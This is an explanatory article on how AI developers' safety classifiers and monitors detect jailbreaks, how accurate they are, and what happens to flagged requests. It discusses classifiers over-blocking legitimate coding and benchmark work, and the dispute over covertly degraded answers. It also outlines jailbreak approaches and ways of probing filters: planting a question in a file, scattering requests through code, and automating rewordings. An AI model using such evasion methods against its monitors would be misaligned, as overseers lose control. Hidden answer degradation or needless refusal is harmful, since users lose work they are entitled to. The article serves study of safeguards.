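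The method also beat the training objective that Sharma and colleagues used for their output classifier. That objective moved gradually towards the highest score so far, so the classifier ended up learning from a single token in each exchange, which can make training harder. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe stopped nearly as many jailbreaks as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more scientific requests that were harmless. This would be a serious fault in a system that refused every flagged request, but it matters much less in the first stage of a cascade.

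The probe and the Haiku classifier also tended to make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than the scores of two ordinary classifiers did, even though all of them had learned from similar data. For this reason the final system keeps the probe's score when it passes an exchange on, and combines it with the classifier's:

final *z* = 0.55 × probe *z* + 0.45 × classifier *z*

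Suppose the probe gives a toxicology student's question a 2, which is high enough to trigger a second check, and the classifier then gives it a −3. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of about 0.44, so the student gets an answer if the threshold is 0.5. If the classifier had given the question a 1, the probability would have been about 0.82 and the system would have blocked it.

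Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate what a model writes more easily than its internal states. The 7,000 stored exchanges are weak evidence, since the people who wrote them weren't trying to beat a probe. The later live tests are better evidence, because attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the complete system.

| System | Compute (first generation = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries by attackers |
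|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

The complete system used less than a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier (3.5 against 150). In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic on for further checking. Anthropic estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4.0 with the system would add about 1 percent to compute, compared with 23.7 percent for the original classifiers.

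The evidence on security is less precise than the evidence on compute. All three later systems read the answer beside its question, and together they had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the older system's rate. This supports exchange classifiers better than the first comparison did, although the team changed the bounties and half of the questions partway through. The counts are too small to show which of the three is the most secure. The probe clearly saved a lot of compute with no visible loss of protection.

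Only a company that runs the main model can use a probe, because the probe needs the model's activations. The company must also train a new probe for each model. A business that uses Claude or GPT through an API (a connection for software) can add its own guard model, but not a probe.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI also runs a cascade, but its first stage checks the conversation's topic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier decides whether the conversation is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. If it is about either, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard checks the answer against a threat taxonomy, a list, sorted by category, of dangerous help a model could give. The reasoning model decides which category the answer falls into, if any, and blocks the answer if that category counts as high risk. For users without special access,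 high-risk help includes developing a chain of exploits, improving a method for growing a toxin, and troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus.

The two systems should handle a student's homework question about cell division differently. Anthropic's probe looks for signs of harm, so it should let the question pass. OpenAI's topic classifier should send it to the reasoning model because it is about biology, and the reasoning model should then clear it. OpenAI's second tier therefore probably spends more of its time on harmless conversations, and each check is slow and takes a lot of compute. In return, the first tier has the easier task of identifying the topic.

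A topic classifier that reads only text could miss the riddle about winter's breath because it hardly looks like chemistry. In July 2026, with GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations. These may help with riddles, because the model has to work out a riddle's meaning before answering. OpenAI uses them in two ways on the larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, but not on the smallest, Luna.

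Some of these classifiers act as extra topic classifiers alongside the older ones that read text. If any of them flags a conversation, the reasoning model checks it. Others detect signs that the model is about to write something harmful, in what OpenAI calls higher-risk use cases. If one of these signs appears, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then either blocks the rest of the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm at this stage briefly delays the answer but doesn't block it.

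OpenAI tested the whole system against the best general-purpose jailbreak that its automated search had found. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0 percent of the tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it. This disguise therefore barely reduced the model's performance, unlike the ones that Cunningham and colleagues measured. With the safeguards on, the success rate with the jailbreak was 10.0 percent. It fell to zero after OpenAI made changes, but OpenAI already knew the attack when it made them. The UK AI Security Institute found general-purpose cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing before launch, often within hours. Unlike real attackers, its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and get its verdicts in real time.

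OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers and activation classifiers, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna use the safeguards of their GPT-5.6 namesakes. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November 2026, still has biology classifiers that are separate from the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example of why this separation is useful. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, asked an early version for help with evading biosecurity screening. With the classifiers off, the model rarely refused. Every version with the full safeguards refused every time. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused these requests even without the classifiers. Until then, the classifiers had made up for a gap in the model's training.

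### When the model reads more than the user types

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It may open dozens of files and web pages for a user who typed a single sentence. The classifiers check this material too, along with content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services. A request can therefore set off a classifier because of text the user didn't type, as Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5.

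For example, a programmer might ask an agent to tidy an old code repository that contains a working exploit, which a former colleague saved as a test case. Or a hospital librarian might ask for a summary of forty papers, one of which describes how a toxin works. Neither request is suspicious, but an exchange classifier judges the request, the files and the answer together.

Ignoring the files would be worse, because an attacker could put the forbidden question in a document and type "please answer the question in the attached file". The attack that scatters a request through a computer program is a more elaborate version of this. The classifier can't reliably distinguish a file the user planted from one the user found.

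The flagged material also stays in the conversation, so Anthropic warns that a user who switches back to the stronger model may trigger the same safeguards again. It suggests editing the earlier message. This is easy if the user typed the flagged text, but harder if it was a paragraph in a search result from an hour ago, especially if the user doesn't know which paragraph it was.

Long tasks also give the classifiers more chances to make a mistake. If each step had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, a 500-step task would have about a 39 percent chance of at least one. Real steps aren't independent, since one troublesome file can cause repeated flags while an ordinary task may run for days without any. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might interrupt legitimate work by long-running agents, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

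Attacks that take many turns are also harder to carry out. OpenAI expects serious misuse in cybersecurity to take dozens or hundreds of turns, and a jailbreak that has to work on every turn is much harder to find than one that has to work once.

With Astra, OpenAI added a monitor for a different danger, that the agent might do something its user never asked for, such as deleting files or sending private data to somebody else. It reads the conversation, the model's private reasoning and its actions. It runs alongside the agent and can pause or end the task, but the agent doesn't wait for it, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor steps in. An innocent user may have a task stopped either on suspicion of misuse or because of the agent's own behaviour.

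How the customer connects to the model determines how much of a task the monitor can reconstruct. Some API requests contain nothing that links them to earlier requests. OpenAI still checks each of these and can alert the customer, but it can't combine them into a full record of the task or pause the task automatically.

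## How accurate are the classifiers, and why do they flag innocent requests?

The best classifiers stop most prepared attacks and flag very few ordinary requests, but most of their flags are probably wrong. Anthropic's 2026 system flags about one request in 2,000, and requests for help with a weapon of mass destruction are almost certainly much rarer. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also started blocking many more requests that are probably harmless.

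### Error rates in published tests

To test for missed attacks, Sharma and colleagues automatically generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, some of which targeted the classifiers. The classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86 to 4.4 percent. To test for false positives, they randomly sampled 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai's free and Pro users. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

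Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in the background on live traffic for a month, ending on January 1, 2026. It would have refused 0.05 percent of requests. This figure includes correct flags, so the false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05 percent.

The new design seems to explain little of the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. The 2026 team's own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic. The exchange classifier and the first cascade refused 0.038 and 0.036 percent, both less than the final system. Different thresholds probably explain part of the fall, because the 2026 team set a stricter limit on refusals of WildChat conversations.

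OpenAI tests its monitors on deliberately difficult examples. For the cyber monitor it launched with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI collected jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Cybersecurity experts labeled these examples. On users' prompts, the monitor had a recall of 77.8 percent and a precision of 37.1 percent. On the model's answers, recall was 88.8 percent and precision was 24.1 percent, so the experts would have allowed about three out of four flagged answers. OpenAI says it put recall first and accepted lower precision.

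These figures don't determine the false positive rate, because OpenAI doesn't give the share of harmful examples in the test. If 100 of 1,000 answers were harmful, the monitor would flag 89 of them. A precision of 24.1 percent would then mean that it also flagged about 280 of the 900 harmless answers, or 31 percent. If 200 were harmful, the false positive rate would be 70 percent. Either rate would make a product unusable on ordinary traffic, but OpenAI chose these examples because they were hard to judge.

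For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the whole two-tier system had a recall of 94.8 percent for biology and 80.6 percent for cybersecurity, again on difficult examples. The system card doesn't report precision, so readers can't tell how many harmless requests the system also flagged.

SecureBio, an outside organization, tested two OpenAI models with BioTIER, a set of requests that it thinks a model should refuse and others that it considers benign. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2 percent of the harmful requests and allowed 99 percent of the benign ones, while GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9 percent and allowed 95.3 percent. Astra therefore missed about half as many harmful requests as Sol but refused nearly five times as many benign ones. The test counts evasive answers as refusals, so the results reflect the combined effect of the model's training and the classifiers.

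| System | Test | Harmful cases caught | Mistakes on innocent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 10,000 generated jailbreaks; 5,000 real conversations | 95.6% | Refusals up 0.38 points |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A month of real traffic | Not part of this test | About 0.05% of requests at most |
| OpenAI cyber monitor, prompts | Difficult examples | 77.8% | 62.9% of flags wrong |
| OpenAI cyber monitor, answers | Difficult examples | 88.8% | 75.9% of flags wrong |
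| GPT-5.6 monitor, biology | Difficult examples | 94.8% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 monitor, cybersecurity | Difficult examples | 80.6% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio's BioTIER | 66.2% | 1% of benign requests refused |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio's BioTIER | 82.9% | 4.7% of benign requests refused |

OpenAI's figure of 94.8 percent and SecureBio's figure of 66.2 percent both describe biology safeguards on GPT-5.6. Much of the gap may come from different definitions of harm, since SecureBio's list of requests to refuse may not match OpenAI's threat taxonomy. SecureBio also noted that the answers it counted as non-refusals varied in how risky they were. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who decided what counts as harmful.

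### What attackers managed

Companies also pay people to attack their safeguards, which is known as red-teaming, and report the hours spent and the results.

| Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | Nobody got answers to all ten questions with one jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public contest, 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four answered all eight questions, one of them with a clearly universal jailbreak |
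| Anthropic's 2026 system | About 1,736 hours | One high-risk jailbreak, which did not answer all eight questions in detail |
| OpenAI's cyber monitor, universal jailbreaks | 1,375 hours | Six complete and 14 partial jailbreaks |
| OpenAI's cyber monitor, individual misses | 2,151 hours | 132 misses confirmed by experts |

A universal jailbreak is a single trick that works on most or all of a set of forbidden questions, which makes it much more useful to an attacker than a trick that works on only one.

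The 2025 Anthropic prototype that produced the strong result also refused almost half of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38-point increase in refusals on a later version. The 2026 results are more convincing because Cunningham and colleagues tested both jailbreaks and live-traffic refusals on the same system. Attackers took 30 hours to find its one high-risk jailbreak. On the team's version of the older design, attackers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each.

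OpenAI's testers found a complete jailbreak for about every 230 hours of work, a much higher rate than Anthropic's. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI's classifier was worse, because its testers asked about cybersecurity, where harmful requests are harder to tell from innocent ones than in the weapons questions Anthropic's testers asked. The companies also defined success differently. OpenAI noticed that skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none, so even the hours are a rough measure.

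Some test conditions helped the attackers. In Anthropic's contest, participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those people found.

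Jailbreaks can remain even when one group of testers finds no serious ones. Four private firms tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company then worked to block them. That search had access to the model's private reasoning and the text of the safeguard policies, and one part of it alone used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard graphics chip.

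### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful. A classifier with 90 percent recall flags 90 of the harmful requests and misses 10. The number of innocent requests it flags depends on its false positive rate.

| | False positive rate of 0.05% | False positive rate of 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Innocent requests flagged | About 5,000 | About 38,000 |
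| Precision | 1.8% | 0.24% |
| Flags per harmful request found | 57 | 423 |

With a recall of *r*, a base rate of *b* and a false positive rate of *f*, the general formula is:

precision = *r* × *b* / [*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)]

Here *b* is only 0.00001, so precision depends mostly on the second part of the denominator, the innocent requests that get flagged. Raising recall to 100 percent would increase precision only from 1.8 to 2 percent. For half of the flags to be right, the classifier could flag no more than about one in 110,000 innocent requests.

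The figure of 100 harmful requests is invented, and the result depends on it. With 1,000 harmful requests, precision at the lower false positive rate would be about 15 percent. Harm appears to be rare even in more common categories. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it write new answers to a sample of past ChatGPT conversations and estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 would break its harassment policy. Serious attempts to build a weapon are presumably much rarer than harassment.

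False positives can also weaken security. If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, finding one harmful request takes nearly five hours at the lower false positive rate and about 35 hours at the higher one. OpenAI lists this "needle-in-a-haystack" problem among the remaining risks of its cyber safeguards and says it can delay the detection of real attackers.

### Why test scores don't carry over to real traffic

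Many test sets contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Suppose the same classifier, with a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.05 percent, is tested on 500 of each. It flags about 450 harmful requests and most likely no harmless ones, so its precision on the test is 100 percent. On the 10 million requests above, its precision is 1.8 percent because its error rates are the same but there are about 20,000 times as many harmless requests.

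A small test also can't measure such a low false positive rate. On a test of 500 harmless requests, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.05 percent has a 78 percent chance of making no mistakes. One that wrongly flags 0.38 percent still has a 15 percent chance of making none, although on real traffic it would flag more than seven times as many harmless requests.

Test requests also differ in kind from ordinary traffic. A test that contrasts questions about nerve agents with requests for cake recipes will make almost any classifier look good. OpenAI's difficult examples make a classifier look worse, because most real requests are much easier to clear than a borderline question about exploits. But harmful requests are also much rarer in real traffic, which lowers precision, so the 37.1 percent precision on difficult prompts could be higher or lower than the precision in daily use.

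Live traffic is the best place to count flags, as Cunningham and colleagues did. It is much less useful for measuring recall, the share of harmful requests that a classifier catches, because nobody knows which unflagged requests were harmful.

### Choosing a threshold

A low precision doesn't by itself show that a company has set its threshold badly. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does:

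expected cost = (harmful requests missed × cost of a miss) + (innocent requests flagged × cost of a false flag)

Suppose the company in the example can choose between two thresholds. The looser one has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.05 percent. The stricter one raises recall to 95 percent and the false positive rate to 0.38 percent. Out of 10 million requests, the stricter threshold catches five more harmful ones and flags about 33,000 more innocent ones. The stricter threshold is worth choosing if a miss does more than 33,000 / 5 = 6,600 times as much harm as a false flag.

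If a false flag wastes ten minutes, 6,600 of them waste 1,100 hours, or a little over half a year of full-time work. If one missed harmful request raises the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by one in a million, and each victim would lose 40 years of life, the expected loss is about 3,500 hours of life. That is more than the time lost to false flags, so the stricter threshold is better under these assumptions. The comparison is crude, but it shows why a company might reasonably accept thousands of false flags to stop one more harmful request.

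The same reasoning gives a rule for a single request. The company should block it if the probability that it is harmful is greater than:

cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

If missing a harmful request is 6,600 times as bad as blocking an innocent one, the company would block any request with more than about a 0.015 percent chance of being harmful. That includes some requests that it is more than 99.9 percent sure are innocent.

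The probability that a request is harmful depends on how common harmful requests are, as well as on the classifier's score. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples and gives a request a score of 0.9. In the training data, nine out of ten requests with that score would be harmful. If one in 100,000 real requests is harmful, and everything else is the same, the probability falls to about 0.009 percent. Developers therefore have to set the threshold by checking how much ordinary traffic it would block.

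### The safety margin

When Anthropic relaunched Fable 5, it explained that its safety margin means a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and had already admitted in its launch announcement that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

The margin allows for the classifier's uncertainty, as in the calculation above, and makes jailbreaks harder. Suppose that requests for dangerous exploits normally score 0.85 and that a disguise lowers the score by 0.1. A threshold of 0.8 would let the disguised request through, while a threshold of 0.5 would still block it, and the attacker would need a much better disguise. But the lower threshold would also block every undisguised request scoring between 0.5 and 0.8, including those from people with no bad intentions.

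In cybersecurity, the margin overlaps considerably with low-risk dual-use work. Debugging and installing patches can set off the classifier, although Anthropic doesn't intend to block them. A programmer's request can therefore be flagged because Anthropic wanted a wide margin, the classifier misjudged it, or both.

Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable in cybersecurity, yet it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The classifier may have become better at telling harmful requests from innocent ones. The count may also exclude innocent requests that the classifier blocks deliberately, since Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

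OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2026. According to OpenAI, the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models, and the company accepts that this gets in the way of innocent users. If the old safeguards already caught most attacks, and attacks didn't become much more common, most of the additional blocks are probably of harmless requests or of dual-use work that OpenAI used to allow. Safeguards that already catch 80 percent of attacks, for example, can catch at most a quarter more.

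OpenAI describes this as a conservative starting point that it will adjust after seeing how people use the model. Before Astra's release two months later, OpenAI again expected "more friction than we ultimately intend".

### The bypass of June 2026

The clearest public example of a company widening a classifier in response to a particular bypass came after Amazon's researchers issued a report about Fable 5. The export controls that followed the report applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

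Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open model from China, could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had worked only within the safety margin and had not exposed any ability unique to Fable 5.

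The company nevertheless trained the new classifier. Its success rate of over 99 percent applies only to the jailbreak technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong.

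Anthropic gives no figure for how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags. Ordinary programmers send far more requests than attackers using this one technique, so even a small rise in the false positive rate could affect many more programmers than the number of attackers the classifier stops.

A month later, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak rates 0 if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer, however easily it works. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that found the flaw before anyone else knew about it would rate highly, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The Amazon finding would probably also rate 0, so the new classifier's main benefit was probably helping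 to get the export controls lifted.

### Is a wide margin worth its cost?

Anthropic's case for a wide margin is strongest in biology. The company says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find anywhere else. It also cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so a classifier that blocks only obvious requests would miss the people Anthropic worries about most. If all this is right, a missed request could do many thousands of times more harm than a false flag, and a wide margin is reasonable.

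But the calculation depends on the block preventing harm. If an attacker can get the same answer from a weaker model, missing the request adds almost no harm, so blocking it doesn't justify any false flags. This objection applies well to the June bypass, since even Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit. Blocking Fable 5 from routine work that other models do freely mostly hurts people who follow the rules.

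Classifiers block some harmless requests as a safety margin because they can't sharply separate them from dangerous ones. The margin isn't meant to withhold harmless help from attackers, but narrowing it would let some dangerous requests through, and the existence of weaker models doesn't make those safe to allow. An attacker might also combine many small pieces of permitted help into something harmful, a risk that OpenAI says researchers have not studied enough.

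When Anthropic sends a flagged request to Opus as a fallback, a user whose task a weaker model can handle may lose little besides time. If help is easy to get elsewhere, the block achieves less, but it also does less harm to the user. The user loses more when Opus also refuses, or when the switch interrupts a long task that needed the stronger model.

The case for a wide margin is much stronger in biology than in routine vulnerability finding. It depends on the claim that the strongest models offer dangerous help that nothing else does, and Anthropic says its tests support this in biology. In cybersecurity, the margin blocks many searches for flaws that other models can already find, and Anthropic would prefer to allow those searches. Blocking them could still be worthwhile if the margin stops enough dangerous requests, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many more harmful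 requests its wider margin catches for each additional innocent one it blocks.

### What the figures cannot show

Most of these figures come from the companies that built the systems. These companies write the rules, choose the test cases and decide which results to publish. Some technical choices can also make a system look better than it is. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues used the same jailbreaks to decide how much weight to give the probe and the classifier and to measure how well the combination worked. Their later tests with live attackers are better evidence. Outside groups such as SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute provide a check, but the companies control these groups' access and publish many of their results.

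The number of missed harms is unknown and would be very hard to measure. In the example with 10 million requests, the classifier misses 10 harmful ones, so a reviewer would have to read about a million unflagged requests to expect to find one. The reviewer might not recognise it either, since it had already got past the classifier. Published recall figures therefore describe attacks that testers thought of or that the company had already caught, and leave out real attackers who succeeded and stayed quiet.

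An average over all traffic also hides how unevenly false flags are distributed. Suppose that virologists and toxicologists send one in every 1,000 requests and receive half of the 5,000 false flags. Then 2,500 of their 10,000 requests, or 25 percent, are blocked, compared with about 0.025 percent for everyone else. The company can still truthfully report an average of 0.05 percent.

When Fable 5 launched, its classifiers blocked almost every biology question but rarely affected people who asked about history or poetry. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when several independent organisations tried to test Fable 5, it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. The share of questions affected varied widely between benchmarks and reached 100 percent on ProgramBench, a coding benchmark.

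## What happens to a request that is flagged?

How much a flag affects the user depends on what the provider does next. The provider can refuse before the model writes anything, stop an answer partway, send the request to a weaker model, or pause so that the user can edit or retry. It can also make the answer worse without telling the user, which Anthropic did briefly in June 2026.

| Response | What an attacker gets | What an innocent user gets |
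|---|---|---|
| Refusal before any output | Nothing, except the knowledge that the attempt failed | Nothing |
| Stopping midway | Whatever has already appeared | An incomplete answer |
| Fallback | Only what the weaker model can and will provide | Usually a usable answer |
| Pause | Nothing until somebody acts | Control over the next step, but the work has to wait |
| Silent alteration | A weakened answer that may look normal | A weakened answer that may look normal |

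Falling back to a weaker model protects against misuse only if that model lacks the dangerous ability or has its own safeguards. This is probably why Anthropic now uses different fallback models for different subjects.

### How fallback works on Claude

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic sent every visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. The current arrangement depends on the type of request and also covers the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

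| Type of request | Where Fable sends it | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology, chemistry and life sciences | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Frontier AI development | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Nowhere | Yes |

Opus 5 wouldn't be much use as a fallback for requests about exploits, because it also passes many of them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes Opus 5 as less capable than Fable 5 at the long biology research projects that could lead to significant risk, so Opus 5 can answer many of the biology questions that Fable's classifiers block.

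Anthropic originally sent suspected attempts to copy Fable's abilities to Opus 4.8 as well. It may have stopped offering a fallback for reasoning extraction because a competitor could also learn from Opus's reasoning. Innocent developers can trigger this block too, because many programs tell a model to fill in a "reasoning" field before it answers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists this among the common causes and suggests asking for a short explanation instead. Ordinary questions such as "why did you do that?" don't trigger the block.

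When Anthropic's apps switch a flagged request from Fable to Opus, the user sees a notice explaining the switch and a label showing which model answered. The conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back. If a user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try Fable again or send it unchanged to a weaker model.

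By contrast, the API returns a refusal for a blocked request unless the developer has set up fallback. The refusal usually includes the category that triggered it. The API reports this as a successful response, so monitoring software that counts only errors will miss it. When the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text.

A developer who wants fallback can let Anthropic choose the model or list up to three models to try in order. The response names the model that answered. For about an hour afterwards, the API sends further requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model. The customer avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail again, but the stronger model doesn't get to handle later steps that it might have been allowed to do.

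### Who pays for a blocked request

At launch, Anthropic did not charge customers for requests that Fable refused before producing any output, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. It now charges for these refusals in three of the four categories above. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attacks on its safeguards, and that it measures few false positives in those three.

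The charge for a refused request does little to deter a single attacker. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens, so 300 variations of a 1,000-token prompt would cost $3. A million variations would cost $10,000, which might be a stronger deterrent. But the charge also rises with the length of the request, so a biologist who asks one question about 500,000 tokens of research papers could pay $5 for a refusal.

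If a classifier stops an answer midway, the customer pays for the input and for the text already produced. A fallback answer from a second model costs extra, at that model's rates.

Switching models could also make a long conversation more expensive because of caching. Anthropic can store a processed copy of a conversation so that the model doesn't have to reprocess it every turn, but each model needs its own copy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 uses a price of 1.25 times the normal input rate for writing to this store and 0.1 times for reading from it. If both models have the same normal rate, the earlier part of the conversation would therefore cost 12.5 times as much on the turn when the switch happens, unless the price is adjusted.

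Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for this difference. Anthropic's built-in fallback applies it automatically. Developers who write their own retry code have to claim it within five minutes and resend essentially the same request, so they can't remove the troublesome passage and still get the refund.

### OpenAI's rerouting and retry option

At first, OpenAI also used automatic fallback. After it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it rerouted traffic from that model to the less capable GPT-5.2 when the traffic looked like a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that a test version of the Codex command-line program showed a notice when this happened and that other versions would get one within days. Some users may therefore have received answers from GPT-5.2 without a notice, although the API's logs named the model.

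OpenAI gave users more choice with GPT-5.6. When a request needs an additional safety check, Codex tells the user that the answer may take longer and may offer a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model that doesn't use this check. If the user waits, the answer continues if it passes. If it fails, the user sees the message "This content can't be shown". OpenAI says that this control won't switch models without telling the user, and that a notice alone doesn't mean it has found a violation.

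Anthropic's automatic switch is more convenient for someone who has left an agent running. OpenAI's option is better for someone who needs a particular model. But the user has to choose before knowing whether the check will clear the original answer, so an impatient user could give up a better answer that was about to arrive.

If OpenAI withholds the answer, its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests narrowing the request to a defensive purpose and leaving out unnecessary exploit details. This could help a programmer who only wants to fix a flaw, but it won't help a penetration tester whose job is to show that the exploit works.

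Businesses that use the API may have to handle interruptions themselves. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that customers with zero data retention, whose requests and answers OpenAI doesn't store, can receive an error while an answer is streaming. GPT-6 Astra also has a separate monitor for unauthorised agent actions. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI may let the user review a paused action and continue, but in the API the task stops.

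### The dispute over Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with visible fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology. According to its original system card, Fable would still answer requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness in ways that "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since replaced this passage, but Simon Willison (2026) preserved it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

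According to the passage, Anthropic could change the prompt that the model received, add sets of numbers called steering vectors to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights. The revised system card reports that early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, but that Anthropic changed the prototypes before launch.

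Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would affect about 30 percent of their requests. AI developers probably send much more than average, so the real share would have been lower, but the overall figure still understates the effect on them.

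Anthropic imposed the restriction partly because its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and partly because it worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. It later told Fortune that it also wanted to protect the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs on them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

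Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, described criticism from open-model researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the policy anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy would help people who argue that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while holding others back, an objection that also applies to a visible restriction.

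Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff". frb1's *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces the full statement from Anthropic's developer account. In it, Anthropic promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API users would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic also warned that there would be more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

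Anthropic argued that the safeguard should be secret because people can probe a visible one. Suppose that one rewording in 100 gets past a classifier. If users can see every block, an attacker can use a program to send all 100 and keep the one that works. When blocks are hidden, the attacker instead gets 100 plausible answers and has to find out which one is sound. For code that trains a large model, this could mean running each version on expensive hardware.

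Keeping the filter secret also allowed it to be narrower. A visible filter needs a wider safety margin because attackers can find the limits of what it blocks. Anthropic said that hidden safeguards let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

But if Fable's code trains a model poorly, an innocent researcher, like an attacker, can't tell whether the idea was bad, Fable made an ordinary mistake, or Anthropic weakened the answer. The researcher might abandon a good idea or publish a false result. Another team that repeats the work might get a different answer because the wording of its requests didn't trigger the filter.

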